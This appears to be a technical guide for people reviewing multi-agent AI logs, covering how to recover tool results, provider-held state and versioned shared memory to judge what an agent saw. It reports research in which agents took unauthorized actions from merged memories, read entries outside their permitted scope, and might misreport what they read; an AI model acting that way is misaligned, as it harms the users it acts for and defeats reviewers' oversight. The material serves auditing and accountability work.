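Often a re-run isn't possible or worth the trouble, so the reviewer has to infer from the order whether the note influenced the agent. The inference is strong when the agent did something specific that only one source could explain. For example, the note is the likely cause if the agent left out every product from Halden Supplies and nothing else in its input mentioned that company unfavorably. An omission is much weaker evidence of the note's influence if the item was also far over budget.

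### What people miss when they overhear

Reading other people's messages is a kind of overhearing, and psychologists have measured how much less overhearers understand than the people being addressed. In an experiment reported in *Understanding by Addressees and Overhearers* (1989), Schober and Clark had a director tell a matcher how to order twelve abstract figures. The pair repeated the task with the same figures over several rounds. Overhearers listened to recordings and tried to put the figures in the same order.

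In an experiment summarized by Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) in *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication*, the matchers were nearly perfect. Overhearers who listened from the start placed about 80% of the figures correctly in the first round and about 90% by the fourth. Those who began listening at the third round placed only 68% to 73% correctly, even when they could stop and restart the tape.

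All the overhearers could see the figures and heard every word of the rounds they listened to, so a missing referent doesn't explain their trouble. *Interaction in dialogue* (Catchpole, 2006) lists the advantages that Schober and Clark attributed to taking part: partners can work out a description together, check whether they have understood each other, and settle on a way of seeing the figure that suits them both. The late overhearers had also missed the rounds in which the pair settled on their descriptions. Once partners agree on a description, they shorten it. Wang and colleagues used conversations that Lockridge and Brennan collected in 2001, in which ten pairs of people matched pictures of dogs and baskets. By the second round, the pairs used about half as many words as in the first.

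"The exclusions we agreed" is that kind of shortened description. A reviewer who has the memory store open may still not know which of its notes the phrase refers to, and needs to see the earlier exchange in which the agents agreed. Rereading the later message more slowly won't help, just as control over the tape didn't seem to help the overhearers.

The comparison with overhearers is limited because a reviewer can search records that the overhearers never had, and two agents that exchange a single instruction haven't built up a private vocabulary. But Fox Tree found in 1999 that overhearers identified figures more accurately from a dialogue than from a monologue, and Catchpole replicated the result. The listener's questions may make the speaker clarify, or the listener may describe the figure differently, which gives an overhearer a second chance to identify it. A reviewer should therefore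 read the recipient's replies along with the instruction. If the purchasing agent answered "Leaving out refurbished toner and everything from Halden", the transcript already shows how it understood the exclusions.

More history doesn't necessarily help a model that overhears a conversation. Wang and colleagues gave seven models the transcripts of the dog and basket conversations, along with the pictures. The pairs had matched every picture correctly, but the highest average accuracy any model reached in a round was 76.5%. Human overhearers had improved from round to round, but the models didn't improve consistently as they read more rounds by the same pair. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the task also tests picture recognition, so the scores are weak evidence of how well a current model would read a purchasing log.

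### When more context makes a review worse

A more direct argument against collecting everything comes from *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which found that models tended to become less accurate at locating a failure as the record grew longer. The paper proposes a filter, DuoTrace, that learns from successful runs what normal steps look like, scores each step of a failed run by how far it departs from that pattern, and keeps the 20% that depart most. For each of these, it also keeps the step that led directly to it and the steps that followed directly from it. A judging model then reads only this selection.

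On the 184 cases of Who&When, the filter improved all six judging methods that Zhang and colleagues tried. Accuracy rose by an average of 11.2 percentage points for identifying the agent at fault and 7.7 for identifying the step. GPT-5 gained the most, going from 44.6% to 62.5% on the agent and from 16.3% to 29.9% on the step. When they varied the selection size for their best method, 20% worked better than smaller or larger selections.

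Random selections of the same size did worse than DuoTrace's, so the gain did not come simply from having less to read. In another test, Zhang and colleagues blanked out 20% of the text fields at random, and accuracy fell by an average of 8.6 points without the filter and 4.7 points with it. Cutting irrelevant material helps a judge, but cutting material the judge needs makes its judgments worse.

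This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' finding that accuracy rose when they added the inputs each step had received. Zhang and colleagues started from logs that never contained those inputs, and accuracy rose when they removed steps. The two sets of scores aren't comparable, since the runs and methods differ, but both suggest keeping an extensive record and reading only a small part of it. Chen and colleagues' main method works roughly that way, opening inputs only as needed. It found the right step in 30.3% of cases, against 28.1% for a model that received the whole trace at once, but a difference of about five cases is weak support. A model that received the trace one step at a time, with the prompt growing as it went, found the right step in 16.7% of cases.

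Reading only selected steps can also hide the cause of a failure. DuoTrace's top 20% of steps missed the true cause in 5 of the 58 longer, hand-designed cases and in 2 of the other 126, although including neighboring steps may have recovered some of them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may omit failures that resemble normal behavior. This is a serious weakness for outside references, because an agent that never received the exclusions would place an order that looked ordinary. Scoring steps by how unusual they are is a reasonable way to find a crash or a strange tool call, but it works poorly for finding a missing note. A reviewer who uses such a filter should also keep the inventory at hand and be able to retrieve the steps the filter left out.

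### Where to stop

The number of possible items to read grows quickly because referents contain references of their own. The shortlist might cite the price quotes, a catalog and a budget, and each of those might cite three more documents. If every item contains three references, following them all three levels down gives

1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40

items, including the original message. With five references per item the total is 156. Real totals are often lower, since several references may lead to the same document, but reading everything is still a bad plan. A reviewer who follows one reference at each level reads four items.

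Before opening anything, the reviewer should write down the question the review has to answer, then follow a reference only if it could plausibly contain something that would change the answer. The reviewer should stop following a chain of references when nothing further along it could change the answer. If the record runs out first, the reviewer has to state what is missing and how the answer depends on it.

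| Question of the review | Branches to follow | Branches to leave |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent order? | The shop's order record | The exclusions, the quotes, the earlier conversation |
| Did the order follow the instruction? | The shortlist and the exclusions as they stood, and the exchange in which the agents agreed on them | How the research agent found the prices |
| Was the agent allowed to place it? | The basket's owner, the login, and any spending limit on the account | The reasons for choosing each product |
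| Were the prices right? | The output of task-quotes-31 and the supplier pages behind it | The basket's owner, the delivery address |
| Why did the agent buy the wrong item? | The logged input of the order call, then whatever supplied the wrong item | Whatever supplied only the other items |

How much the reviewer must learn about a referent also depends on the question. A reviewer judging whether the order followed the instruction only needs to compare the order with the exclusions. Judging whether the purchasing agent was at fault also requires knowing whether the agent could access the exclusions and whether it received them. Only a claim about why the agent acted as it did needs evidence about whether the exclusions influenced it.

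A reviewer rarely needs to go more than a level or two down to answer the first three questions in the table. The last question can require going much deeper, because early mistakes are hard to recognize. In the Magentic-One runs, Chen and colleagues' method found the right step in 52% of the cases where that step fell in the last third of the run, but in only 8% where it fell in the first third. The reviewer should therefore trace the wrong item back to where it entered, then look forward again for any agent whose job was to catch it, since by Chen and colleagues' definition a missed check can be the decisive step.

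Suppose the office asks why it received refurbished toner. The reviewer opens the logged input of the order call and finds the toner in the shortlist, but no exclusions anywhere. The memory store's history shows that the note listing the exclusions existed. The purchasing agent's configuration shows that it had a search tool but started without the coordinator's history, and the trace contains no search. The agent was therefore told to apply exclusions it had not received, and it neither looked them up nor asked for them. Because the note was not in the input, the reviewer does not need a re-run to find out whether the agent ignored it. The reviewer has read the message and four other records, and does not need to check the price quotes, the basket's owner or the delivery address.

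## Recovering tool results that never entered the conversation

Suppose the office also asks whether it overpaid for the toner. The price came from /work/shortlist.csv, which the research agent compiled in task-quotes-31. The agent then told the coordinator, "Shortlist ready, with the cheapest offer for each of the 12 products." To check that claim, a reviewer needs the offers that didn't make the list. If the agent had a program sort the search results, even the agent's working context may not contain those offers.

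### From the tool to the code to the message

In ordinary tool use, the harness puts each result into the model's working context. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* describes another route, which has five steps:

1. The model writes Python code that calls tools as functions.
2. Anthropic runs the code in a container, an isolated computing environment on its servers.
3. When the code calls a tool, it pauses, and Anthropic's API (the interface through which other software uses its models) passes the call to the developer's application.
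4. The application runs the tool and sends back the result, which goes to the paused code and not to the model.
5. When the code finishes, the model receives what the code printed and continues from there.

The model reads only the output in step 5, but its next message can depend entirely on the result in step 4. In the documentation's example, a user asks for the top five customers by revenue in the last quarter, and Claude writes code that queries a sales database. A reviewer can follow what happened using four log records linked by two IDs.

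| Record | IDs | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Request to run code | id: srvtoolu_abc123 | The Python code |
| Database call | id: toolu_def456; caller's tool_id: srvtoolu_abc123 | The query |
| Result of the database call | tool_use_id: toolu_def456 | The rows |
| Output of the code | tool_use_id: srvtoolu_abc123 | The printed list |

The caller field links the database call to the code that made it. If its type is "direct", the model made the call itself and the result went into the model's working context. If the type names a version of the code execution tool, the result went to the code identified by tool_id. A script can use this field to separate the results the model received from those that only code received.

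If the application takes more than about four minutes to answer a call, the code gets a timeout error, and Claude typically makes the call again. The log may then contain two results for the same query, and the reviewer has to work out which one the code used. If the tool placed orders instead of reading a database, both orders may have gone through.

OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes a similar feature that uses JavaScript. The code is in an item of type `program`, and each call the code makes has a `caller_id` that matches the program's `call_id`. A `program_output` item with the same `call_id` contains the final result.

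### What the printed output can prove

In the customer example, the code printed five customers with their revenues, and Claude reported that together they had generated $167,500. A reviewer who has the printed list can check the total:

45,000 + 38,000 + 32,000 + 28,500 + 24,000 = 167,500

The list doesn't show that these were the top five. The code sorted the rows by revenue and kept the first five, which gives the right answer only if the query returned exactly one row for every customer. If the database tool had returned only the first 100 rows, or if each row had been a single purchase, the same code could have printed a wrong list that looked just as convincing. To rule this out, the reviewer needs the query and all the rows. The documentation prints only the first two rows, so its readers can't check the ranking either. Another sample output on the same page at least gives the number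 of records the five came from, 847.

Printed output is therefore good evidence about the items in it, but claims that use words such as "top", "cheapest" or "only" also depend on the items the code left out. In an example from Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, code reads more than 2,000 expense items for 20 employees and prints the two or three people who exceeded their travel budgets. If the expense tool returned only half of one person's items, that person's name might be missing from the output, just as it would be if they had stayed within budget.

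The reviewer should first ask the developer for the full tool_result with the matching ID, because the developer's application ran the query and sent the rows back. If the application didn't log the result, the container may still have the data. Python variables persist when later requests reuse a container, and Anthropic keeps containers for up to 30 days. Someone with access to the account may therefore be able to reopen this one by its ID and print the variable `rows`, if no later code has overwritten it.

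In OpenAI's version, each program runs in a fresh environment that keeps no state afterward, so there is nothing like this to reopen. OpenAI advises developers to specify what evidence a program must output along with its answer. In its example, a program reports a shortage of 0 units together with the 42 units in stock and the 31 requested, so a reviewer can check the subtraction. Two numbers are easy to include, but the evidence for a ranking includes every lower-ranked row, and printing them all would put back into the context the text the program was supposed to keep out.

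### Why developers use it anyway

Programmatic calling can save a lot of money. Anthropic found that it cut billed input tokens by about 38% on a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, without changing accuracy. On web research benchmarks, adding it to basic search tools improved performance by an average of 11% and used 24% fewer input tokens. In production traffic, it typically saved 20% to 40% on requests that defined 10 to 49 tools.

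The savings disappear when an agent makes a few short calls in sequence. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for airlines, shops and phone companies, each turn needs only one or two calls, and programmatic calling cost about 8% more without changing the scores. Starting a container and writing a script add overhead, and the script saves little if the model has to read each result before choosing the next step.

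Anthropic measured its own product, but the results include a case where the product did worse, and the explanation for the difference is plausible. The measurements suggest that reviewers will mostly encounter the practice in large searches and bulk lookups, where what the code discarded also matters most.

Some developers also keep tool results out of the conversation to protect privacy. Anthropic points out that code can copy customers' email addresses and phone numbers from a spreadsheet into a sales database without the model reading them. A reviewer may need separate permission to see data left out for this reason.

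### Crediting the model with what only the code read

A reviewer who obtains the full rows can make the opposite mistake and assume Claude read them. Suppose the rows show that the sixth-largest customer stopped buying halfway through the quarter. The reviewer might blame Claude for not mentioning this, even though Claude received only the five printed rows.

A reviewer can easily assume the model saw a result that was meant only for the code, because both kinds of result have the same format in the log. The application also sends these results to Anthropic's API as part of the conversation history, so they appear in a log of the request. A logged request is normally the best evidence of what the model received, but here the API withholds part of it from the model. The reviewer has to check the caller field before counting a tool result as something the model knew.

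Logs of web searches can mislead in the same way. In recent versions of the tool described in Anthropic's *Web search tool*, Claude by default writes code that filters search results before they enter its context. The API's response still includes the unfiltered results by default, so the log contains results that Claude may never have read. If the developer sets response_inclusion to "excluded", the log omits both the results and the code's search calls once the code has finished.

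According to Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, a command's result lists the ID of each file the API captured, but Claude doesn't receive this list. A file ID in the log therefore doesn't show that Claude knew the file had been saved.

### Truncated outputs

Harnesses also shorten tool results without any code from the model. By default, Strands Agents, an open-source agent framework, waits until the context overflows and then cuts tool results to their first and last 200 characters. It also has a plugin that stores large results separately and leaves the model a preview and a reference. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a system that similarly saves large outputs to a scratch file, and later replaces old outputs in the context with "[pruned]".

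If the model received only a preview of a tool result, it never had the rest unless it opened the file, so the reviewer should look for a later call that did so. A "[pruned]" marker can look similar in a log, but it replaces output the model did receive, and whatever the tool originally returned should be in the logged inputs of earlier calls. The agent's operator can supply those inputs and the scratch files. Cutting a result to 400 characters saves no copy of the rest, so the reviewer has to ask for the trace in that case.

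Versioned storage makes the request simpler. Solace Agent Mesh, a platform for running groups of agents, saves larger text results as artifacts and gives the model a short reference with the name, version, size and a preview. Versions never change once saved, so the operator can retrieve the exact version listed in the reference.

The same platform can also add text the model didn't write to the model's messages. An agent can include a placeholder for an artifact in its reply, and the software that delivers the reply replaces the placeholder with the file's content. The recipient may therefore get a full report when the model has read only a preview of it. To tell which words the model wrote, the reviewer needs the reply as it was before delivery.

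### Memory pointers

*Solving Context Window Overflow in AI Agents* (Labate, Azevedo and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that keeps large tool results out of the context even when the next tool needs all of the data. A wrapper around each tool stores a large result in the agent's runtime memory and gives the model a path to it, made from the tool's name and a unique identifier. When the model passes this path to another tool, that tool's wrapper replaces it with the stored data before the tool runs.

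The first test was a chemistry task in which one tool describes a molecule as a grid of 2,097,152 numbers (128 × 128 × 128) and a second tool uses the grid to find similar molecules. The ordinary method failed because the grid was far larger than the model could take in. With pointers, the agent completed the task using an average of 1,234 tokens over 50 runs. In a second test, the agent extracted the ingredients from a product safety sheet that was short enough for either method. Pointers reduced the average token use from 6,411 to 842 and the time from 43 seconds to 11.

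The published log of the chemistry task includes the agent's starting molecule, the path to the grid, the call that used that path, and the final list of ten similar molecules, but not the grid itself. If the first tool had produced a faulty grid, only the molecules and scores at the end of the log would differ, and few readers would notice anything wrong with them.

The stored data belongs to whoever runs the agent, but the runtime memory is temporary, so the path may no longer point to anything once the process ends. A reviewer should ask the operator whether the process is still running and, if so, request an export of the value at that path. Otherwise, the best hope is a log from the tools, since each tool received the actual data. The message that gives the path also includes the original tool's name and arguments, so the reviewer knows which call to look for.

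### Tools that the provider runs

When the model's provider runs a tool, the developer's application may never receive the result in readable form. Anthropic's *Server tools* explains that the IDs of these calls begin with srvtoolu_ in Anthropic's logs. What the developer can see varies by provider and tool.

| Tool | What the developer can get |
|---|---|
| Anthropic web search | Each page's address, title and last update, and up to 150 characters of text per citation |
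| OpenAI web search | The results and their sources, on request |
| OpenAI file search | The text it found, the file names and relevance scores, on request |
| Google Search | The queries and search suggestions |
| Google URL Context | The addresses and whether each retrieval worked |
| Google File Search | Neither the query nor the result |

The Google rows come from Google's *Combine built-in tools and function calling* and apply when a developer combines these tools with others in one request. Google also returns an encrypted "thought signature" that the application has to send back so that the model keeps its context. Anthropic similarly returns the text of web pages as an encrypted string, which the developer can't read. The application stores the string and sends it back in later requests, and the API decrypts it for the model.

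A reviewer could try continuing the saved conversation and asking Claude to quote the page. Claude would generate a new answer and might misquote the page, so the answer is weaker evidence than a copy of the text.

OpenAI's tool results are easier to get, but the application has to request them. OpenAI's *Create a model response* lists the values a developer can add to a request's `include` parameter, such as `file_search_call.results` for the passages that a file search found. If the application didn't add them, a reviewer can try later with the request documented in *List input items*, which returns the stored inputs of a given response and accepts the same parameter.

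### Conversation state held by a provider

A provider can also store the conversation itself. With OpenAI, an application can send only the user's new message and the previous response's ID, in the `previous_response_id` field. The application's log of that request might contain only the message and the ID, although the model received the whole conversation. OpenAI also offers a Conversation object, which stores messages, tool calls and tool outputs under a lasting ID.

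To recover the content stored under one of these IDs, the reviewer needs someone with access to the developer's account, who can open the response in OpenAI's dashboard or request its input items through the API. OpenAI keeps responses for 30 days by default, and there may be nothing to retrieve if the application set `store` to false.

Google has an equivalent field, previous_interaction_id. A developer can retrieve a stored interaction with interactions.get, which returns the user's input, the tool calls and results, and the model's output. The ID carries over only the conversation's inputs and outputs. The application must resend the system instructions and the list of tools with every request, so the reviewer should ask the developer for the versions in use on that day. The purchasing agent could have a rule, such as "always choose the lowest price", that appears in those instructions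 but not in the conversation history.

Encrypted state is harder to recover because someone who has a copy still can't read it. OpenAI can compact a conversation into an encrypted item that it describes as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". In one version of this process, described in the OpenAI developer forum post *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, user messages stay word for word, while a single encrypted item replaces the assistant's messages, tool calls, tool results and reasoning. A log made after compaction may therefore contain all the user's questions but none of the tool results behind the answers.

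The reviewer should ask for the items from before the compaction, either from the application's own log or, if storage was on, from the earlier responses stored at OpenAI. If storage was off and the application dropped those items without logging them, there may be no readable copy left.

### Why repeating the query is weak evidence

If the original result is gone, the tool can be run again, but the new result will reflect the day of the rerun rather than the day of the original call. A query for "the last quarter" covers October to December if it runs in January, but January to March if it runs in April. Even if the query specifies exact dates, refunds and corrections may have changed the figures since the first run.

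Web searches are even less repeatable. Google notes that its built-in tools rely on location and the current time, and developers can also set a location for Anthropic's search. A reviewer in another country may get different suppliers or prices. If the model wrote code to filter the original search results, a new run may also filter them differently.

If rerunning a query gives a different result, that doesn't show that the agent misreported the first one, because the data may have changed. A matching result is somewhat better evidence. If the new query returns the same five customers the agent reported, with exactly the same revenues, the original data was probably much the same. It still doesn't prove that the agent's ranking was right, because a customer who was in fourth place at the time may have dropped to ninth when someone corrected their record.

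Running a tool again can also repeat its side effects, such as placing an order through a live checkout. OpenAI advises developers to build tools that prevent this, but a reviewer can't assume they did.

Re-running the code on the saved rows gives much stronger evidence than re-running the tool. The code in the customer example only sorts a list and prints the first five entries, so the same rows always give the same output. If the output matches the list printed in the log, the reviewer can be fairly confident that the saved rows are the right ones and can then check whether anything is missing from them.

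### The supplier search behind shortlist.csv

Suppose the research agent ran on Claude, and the office's own application provided a tool called search_offers. In the log of task-quotes-31, the reviewer finds 12 calls to this tool, one for each product. The caller field in every call has the same tool_id, which identifies a single piece of code. The code sorted each product's offers by price, wrote the first one to shortlist.csv, and printed the product, supplier and price.

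The printed output lists the toner at $31, which matches the shortlist, but it doesn't show any other offers. The reviewer asks the developer for the 12 tool results, which contain 340 offers. The $31 toner had the lowest list price but a $9 delivery charge. Another supplier offered the same toner for $35 with free delivery, so the agent's choice cost the office $5 more.

The log doesn't show that the research agent knew this. The delivery charges went to the agent's code, which didn't print them. The fault is in that code, which compared the wrong figure. If the tool's description listed a delivery field, the agent had reason to include it. Nothing here suggests that the agent saw the cheaper offer and concealed it.

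The reviewer also has to find the right shortlist.csv. If the code saved the file in Anthropic's container, it may still be there. Someone with account access can then reopen the container and ask Claude to copy the file to the output directory, where the API makes it available for download. But the purchasing agent may have read a file on the office's own disk. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes wrongly acts as if its container and the developer's machine share files, so /work/shortlist.csv could be a different file in each place.

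The review would be harder if the agent had used Anthropic's web search instead. The office would have the suppliers' web addresses, some encrypted text, and perhaps a short quotation with a price. A new search a week later might show the second supplier at $42, because a sale had ended or the site charges more in the reviewer's region. If nobody kept the original offers, the reviewer can confirm that the shortlist gave a price of $31 and that the code chose by list price, but not whether any supplier was cheaper on the day of the original search.

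## Recovering shared memory as it stood when it was read

Shared memory is the hardest referent to recover because an entry may go through several versions in an hour, and different agents may read different ones, whereas a tool result has one original, even if nobody kept it. Any agent with write access can change an entry, and the store may merge it with other entries or overwrite it. If an agent finds the entry by searching, the result also depends on the query, the rest of the index and when the search runs. An agent that looks up "the exclusions we agreed" can therefore find different exclusions from the ones the writing agent meant.

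### The order from Borel

Suppose the office places another order with the same message, and this time the exclusions entry in shared memory names two suppliers, Acme and Borel.

| Time | Event | Suppliers the entry excludes |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The coordinator saves version 3 | Acme, Borel |
| 10:05 | The coordinator sends its message | Acme, Borel |
| 10:07 | Another agent removes Borel (version 4) | Acme |
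| 10:09 | The purchasing agent reads the entry and orders from Borel | Acme |
| 10:20 | An agent restores Borel (version 5) | Acme, Borel |
| Next day | The reviewer opens the entry | Acme, Borel |

The edit history shows that the purchasing agent followed the version of the entry it read, although a reviewer who sees only the order from Borel and the current entry, which excludes Borel, would conclude that the agent disobeyed. The reviewer now needs to find out which agent removed the exclusion at 10:07, why, and whether it was allowed to. The removal may have been a mistake that someone corrected at 10:20, or it may have been right and the restoration wrong.

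Shared memory may differ between the times when a message is written, sent, read and reviewed. Here the text is the same at sending and at review, so a reviewer who compares those two versions, even by content hash, finds no change and becomes more confident in the wrong conclusion. The version at 10:05 shows what the coordinator meant by "the exclusions we agreed", but to judge the purchasing agent, the reviewer needs the version that agent read.

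The time of the order is a poor substitute for the time of the read, because an agent may work for several minutes in between. Suppose the agent had read the entry at 10:06, while it still excluded Borel, and at 10:09 had bought from a more expensive supplier. A reviewer who checked the store as of 10:09 would find Borel allowed and wonder why the agent paid more. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) calls this pattern stale generation. Agent A reads a value, agent B changes it, and A then finishes its own write using the old value:

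A's read < B's write < A's write

In the example, that is 10:06 < 10:07 < 10:09. The formal definition covers writes to the shared store, but an order can go out of date in the same way.

### Which records settle the question

What the reviewer can conclude about the order from Borel depends on which records survive.

| What survives | What the reviewer can conclude |
|---|---|
| Today's text | The order looks like disobedience |
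| Today's text and the time of its last change, 10:20 | The entry changed after the order, so today's text can't settle the matter |
| Every version with its time | The agent followed version 4 if it read the entry after 10:07, and disobeyed version 3 if it read the entry before then |
| Every version, and a log of reads | The agent read version 4 and followed it |
| All of these, and the writer and source of each change | Which agent removed Borel, and what it relied on |

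Even a complete version history may not show which version an agent read. The purchasing agent received the message at 10:05 and ordered at 10:09, but version 3 was current only until 10:07, so the agent could have read either version 3 or a later one. A logged read time may not settle this, because clocks can be wrong. If the agent's machine ran three minutes fast, a read logged at 10:09 happened at 10:06, when version 3 was still current. The best record is the version number that the store returned, because it doesn't depend on a clock.

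A version number also accounts for delays inside the store. *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (2026) compares agents that share a memory to processors in a computer, where one processor's write may take time to become visible to the others. A read just after 10:07 might therefore still return version 3. The delay can be short. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) tested their own memory service, MemClaw, in its strong write mode and found that new entries became visible within about the time of one search request, although a coarser test had suggested tens of seconds.

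Shah and Kathrotia want the harness to keep these records because a model may misreport what it read. In their scheme, the harness logs a hash of each memory it loads into the working context. When an agent writes to memory, the harness logs the writer and the IDs of the passages the new entry is based on.

The log should also include writes that the store rejected. MemClaw checks for near-duplicates before it checks for contradictions, and Margalit and colleagues found that the duplicate check could reject an entry that contradicted an older one. For example, "Exclude Acme" and "Exclude Acme and Borel" are nearly the same text. If a filter like this had blocked an attempt to restore Borel at 10:08, a history of accepted changes would not show the attempt.

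### When a fact held and when the store recorded it

The restoration at 10:20 may mean that the office banned Borel again at that time, in which case the 10:09 order broke no rule. Or the ban may have applied all morning and an agent was correcting a mistaken removal. In that case, the office bought from a banned supplier, even though the purchasing agent did nothing wrong. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) explains that a memory that stores only one time per fact can't distinguish a change in the world from a later correction of the record.

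Some stores therefore keep two times for each fact: valid time, the period in which the fact was true, and recording time, when the store recorded it. *Time and Space* (2026) uses a trip as an example. "Did I know about the trip before I paid for it?" is a question about recording time, while whether the trip was still planned on January 27 is a question about valid time. The purchasing agent could act only on what the store had recorded, so it should be judged by recording time, but whether the office dealt with a banned supplier depends on valid time.

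Islam, Shuvo and colleagues (2026) built *LEDGER*, a memory for coding agents that can answer questions as of an earlier date. In their example, a user states on day 1 that a service runs on the database PostgreSQL 14, and a migration log gives PostgreSQL 16 on day 9. On day 10, LEDGER gives version 16 as the current answer and version 14 as the answer for day 6, because the update gave the old value an end date instead of erasing it. An outdated document on day 3 gives version 12. LEDGER keeps that value for audit but never returns it to an agent, so a reviewer who finds it in the store can't assume any agent received it.

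However, LEDGER's two times are always equal, so if a user writes "we migrated last Tuesday", LEDGER dates the change to the time of the message, not to Tuesday. It would likewise treat the 10:20 restoration as the start of a new ban.

Deletion also limits what a reviewer can recover. On day 12 of the example, the user asks the system to forget the database. LEDGER erases the past values along with the current one and keeps only a marker that something was deleted, so on day 13 it can no longer return even the value that held on day 6. This protects the user's privacy, but a reviewer can learn only that a value existed. Islam and colleagues note that the deletion doesn't reach earlier snapshots or run logs, so a copy may survive there until an operator clears them separately.

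### Rebuilding a past state

If the store can't answer questions about the past, a reviewer can rebuild an earlier state from a snapshot, which is a full copy of the store at one moment, and a log of later changes:

state at time *t* = latest snapshot before *t* + all changes since then, up to *t*

Suppose the office takes a snapshot every midnight, and the latest one contains version 2 of the entry, which excludes only Acme. To rebuild the entry as of 10:09, the reviewer goes through these steps:

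1. Start from the snapshot, which excludes Acme.
2. Apply the 10:00 change, which adds Borel. The entry now excludes Acme and Borel.
3. Apply the 10:07 change, which removes Borel. The entry excludes only Acme.
4. Stop, because the next change came at 10:20.

The reviewer can also work backward from today's entry by undoing the 10:20 change, which gives the same answer in one step. For this to work, the log must contain the old text as well as the new, or at least describe the change exactly. A line that reads "entry set to: Acme, Borel" doesn't show what the entry contained before.

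*What Could the Agent See at 19:05?* (2026), which replays invented office scenarios to test agents, works backward from the final state of each record. It computes in advance how the record differed at each earlier moment and stores only those differences. To show what a particular person could see at 19:05, it then removes everything that person had no permission to read.

A reviewer of shared memory needs that last step too, since agents sharing a store may have different levels of access, as Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes. But permission settings show only what an agent was supposed to be able to read. In MemClaw, Margalit and colleagues found that an agent could get an entry outside its permitted scope by requesting it by ID. The operator closed this gap during the study.

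If both logs and snapshots exist, rebuilding the state in both directions is worthwhile. If the two results disagree, the log is missing a change, or someone edited the store outside the logged route.

### Four ways of keeping memory

How much of this work the reviewer has to do depends on how the store handles changes.

| Design | What happens on a change | What a reviewer can recover | What can mislead |
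|---|---|---|---|
| Overwritten entries | New text replaces old text | Today's text, unless there is a separate history | Today's text looks like what the agent read |
| Append-only log | A new line joins the old ones | Every past state, by replaying the log | An agent may have read an outdated line beside the current one |
| Versioned entries | The current version closes and a new one opens | The text at any time for which versions remain | The versions don't show which one an agent read |
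| Search index with logged queries and results | Later searches may return different entries | What each search returned | A repeated search may give a different result |

Overwriting entries is the worst design for a reviewer, though a separate history of changes can make up for it. Mem0, a memory service for agents, offers such a history. Each item in it gives the old and new text, the type of change (add, update or delete), the time and the conversation that led to the change, and can also include the agent's ID. In the purchasing example, the item for 10:07 would contain both versions of the exclusions and the conversation in which another agent decided to remove Borel.

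An append-only log preserves the most, but it can make agents less reliable. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which append-only memories did worse than no memory once earlier facts had reversed, whereas revoking contradicted entries kept accuracy up. An agent that finds "exclude Borel" and "Borel is fine" in the same search has no clear instruction to follow, and the reviewer has to allow for that before blaming the agent. The log is also hard to trim because, according to *Always-On Agents*, removing old lines breaks the record of where later information came from.

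Versioned entries are a good compromise because agents can work with the current text while reviewers can still read earlier versions. In *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026), an update puts an end time on the current version and creates a new one, and a deletion leaves the old versions in place. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* and Google Cloud's *Memory revisions* describe similar services, which save an unchangeable version each time a memory changes.

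These versions may not last. *Claude Managed Agents*, a set of third-party notes, reports that Anthropic keeps versions for 30 days, and the most recent ones even after that. Developers can also redact a version, according to Anthropic's *Memory Versions*. *Vertex AI Agent Engine introduced Memory Revisions!*, a developer forum post, says that a deleted memory on Google's service can be recovered for 48 hours. A reviewer should therefore export the history as soon as a dispute arises.

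Anthropic's memory store appears to the agent as a folder, and the agent opens entries with its ordinary file tools. If the harness logs tool calls and their results, reviewers can find each read in the trace, along with the text it returned.

Memory search is harder to reconstruct because the result also depends on the other entries in memory. A similarity search turns the query and each entry into lists of numbers and returns the entries whose numbers are closest to the query's. Suppose the purchasing agent searches for "supplier exclusions" and receives the three closest entries, with the exclusions third. By the next day, another agent has saved a note on supplier rules that matches the query better. The same search now leaves out the exclusions, although nobody has edited them, so the reviewer may wrongly conclude that the purchasing agent never received them.

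Entries can also expire. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Memory Bank* lets developers set a time limit after which the service removes a memory automatically. To repeat an old search faithfully, a reviewer would need every entry as it was at the time, the settings of the index, the model that computed the numbers and the exact query, which the harness may have composed from the user's latest input. The harness can much more easily log each query with the ID and version of every entry it returned. If the store also keeps old versions, this log can be short because the reviewer can look up the text. Logging queries and keeping old versions together serve a reviewer better than any of the four designs alone.

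### What merging leaves out

The history shows which agent removed Borel at 10:07, so the question now is why it did so. Suppose that agent had found a memory that reads "Borel is an approved supplier." The claim came from a sales quote Borel had sent, which the research agent had read days earlier. When the memory system merged that day's history into short notes, it kept the claim but dropped the source, so the agent that found the note took it for the office's own decision.

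In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) use the term "authority collapse" for when merging keeps a claim but drops its source's limits on how the claim may be used. This can happen even when the claim is true. For example, a calendar can show that Tuesday at three is free, but that doesn't mean the user wants a meeting then.

The paper measures the problem using 350 pairs of agent histories. Both histories in a pair contain the same claim, but in one the user states it directly, and in the other it comes only from a source that can't authorize the later action, such as a third-party report or the assistant's own suggestion. Seven models turned the histories into memories under seven sets of instructions, most of them adapted from existing memory systems. Another model then judged whether each saved memory implied more authority than its source had.

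Authority collapse occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations of model and instructions, affecting between 2.6% and 44.3% of the 350 unauthorized claims in each. The remaining combination saved none of its unauthorized claims, so there were no saved claims that could lose their limits.

On average, the limits disappeared in 17.8% of cases and survived in 8.2%, while in the other 74.0% the system didn't save the claim. The low overall rate is therefore mostly due to forgetting. When a system did save an unauthorized claim, it dropped the limits about two times in three:

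17.8 / (17.8 + 8.2) = 68%

Zhan and colleagues also tested what agents do with such memories. When the memory didn't mention its source, the models took the forbidden action in 50.3% of cases. They took the same action in 49.4% of cases where the user had authorized it, so they evidently weren't distinguishing authorized actions from forbidden ones. Mentioning the source in the memory's wording reduced forbidden actions only to 40.5%. Adding a separate, correct authority label as well reduced them to 2.7%.

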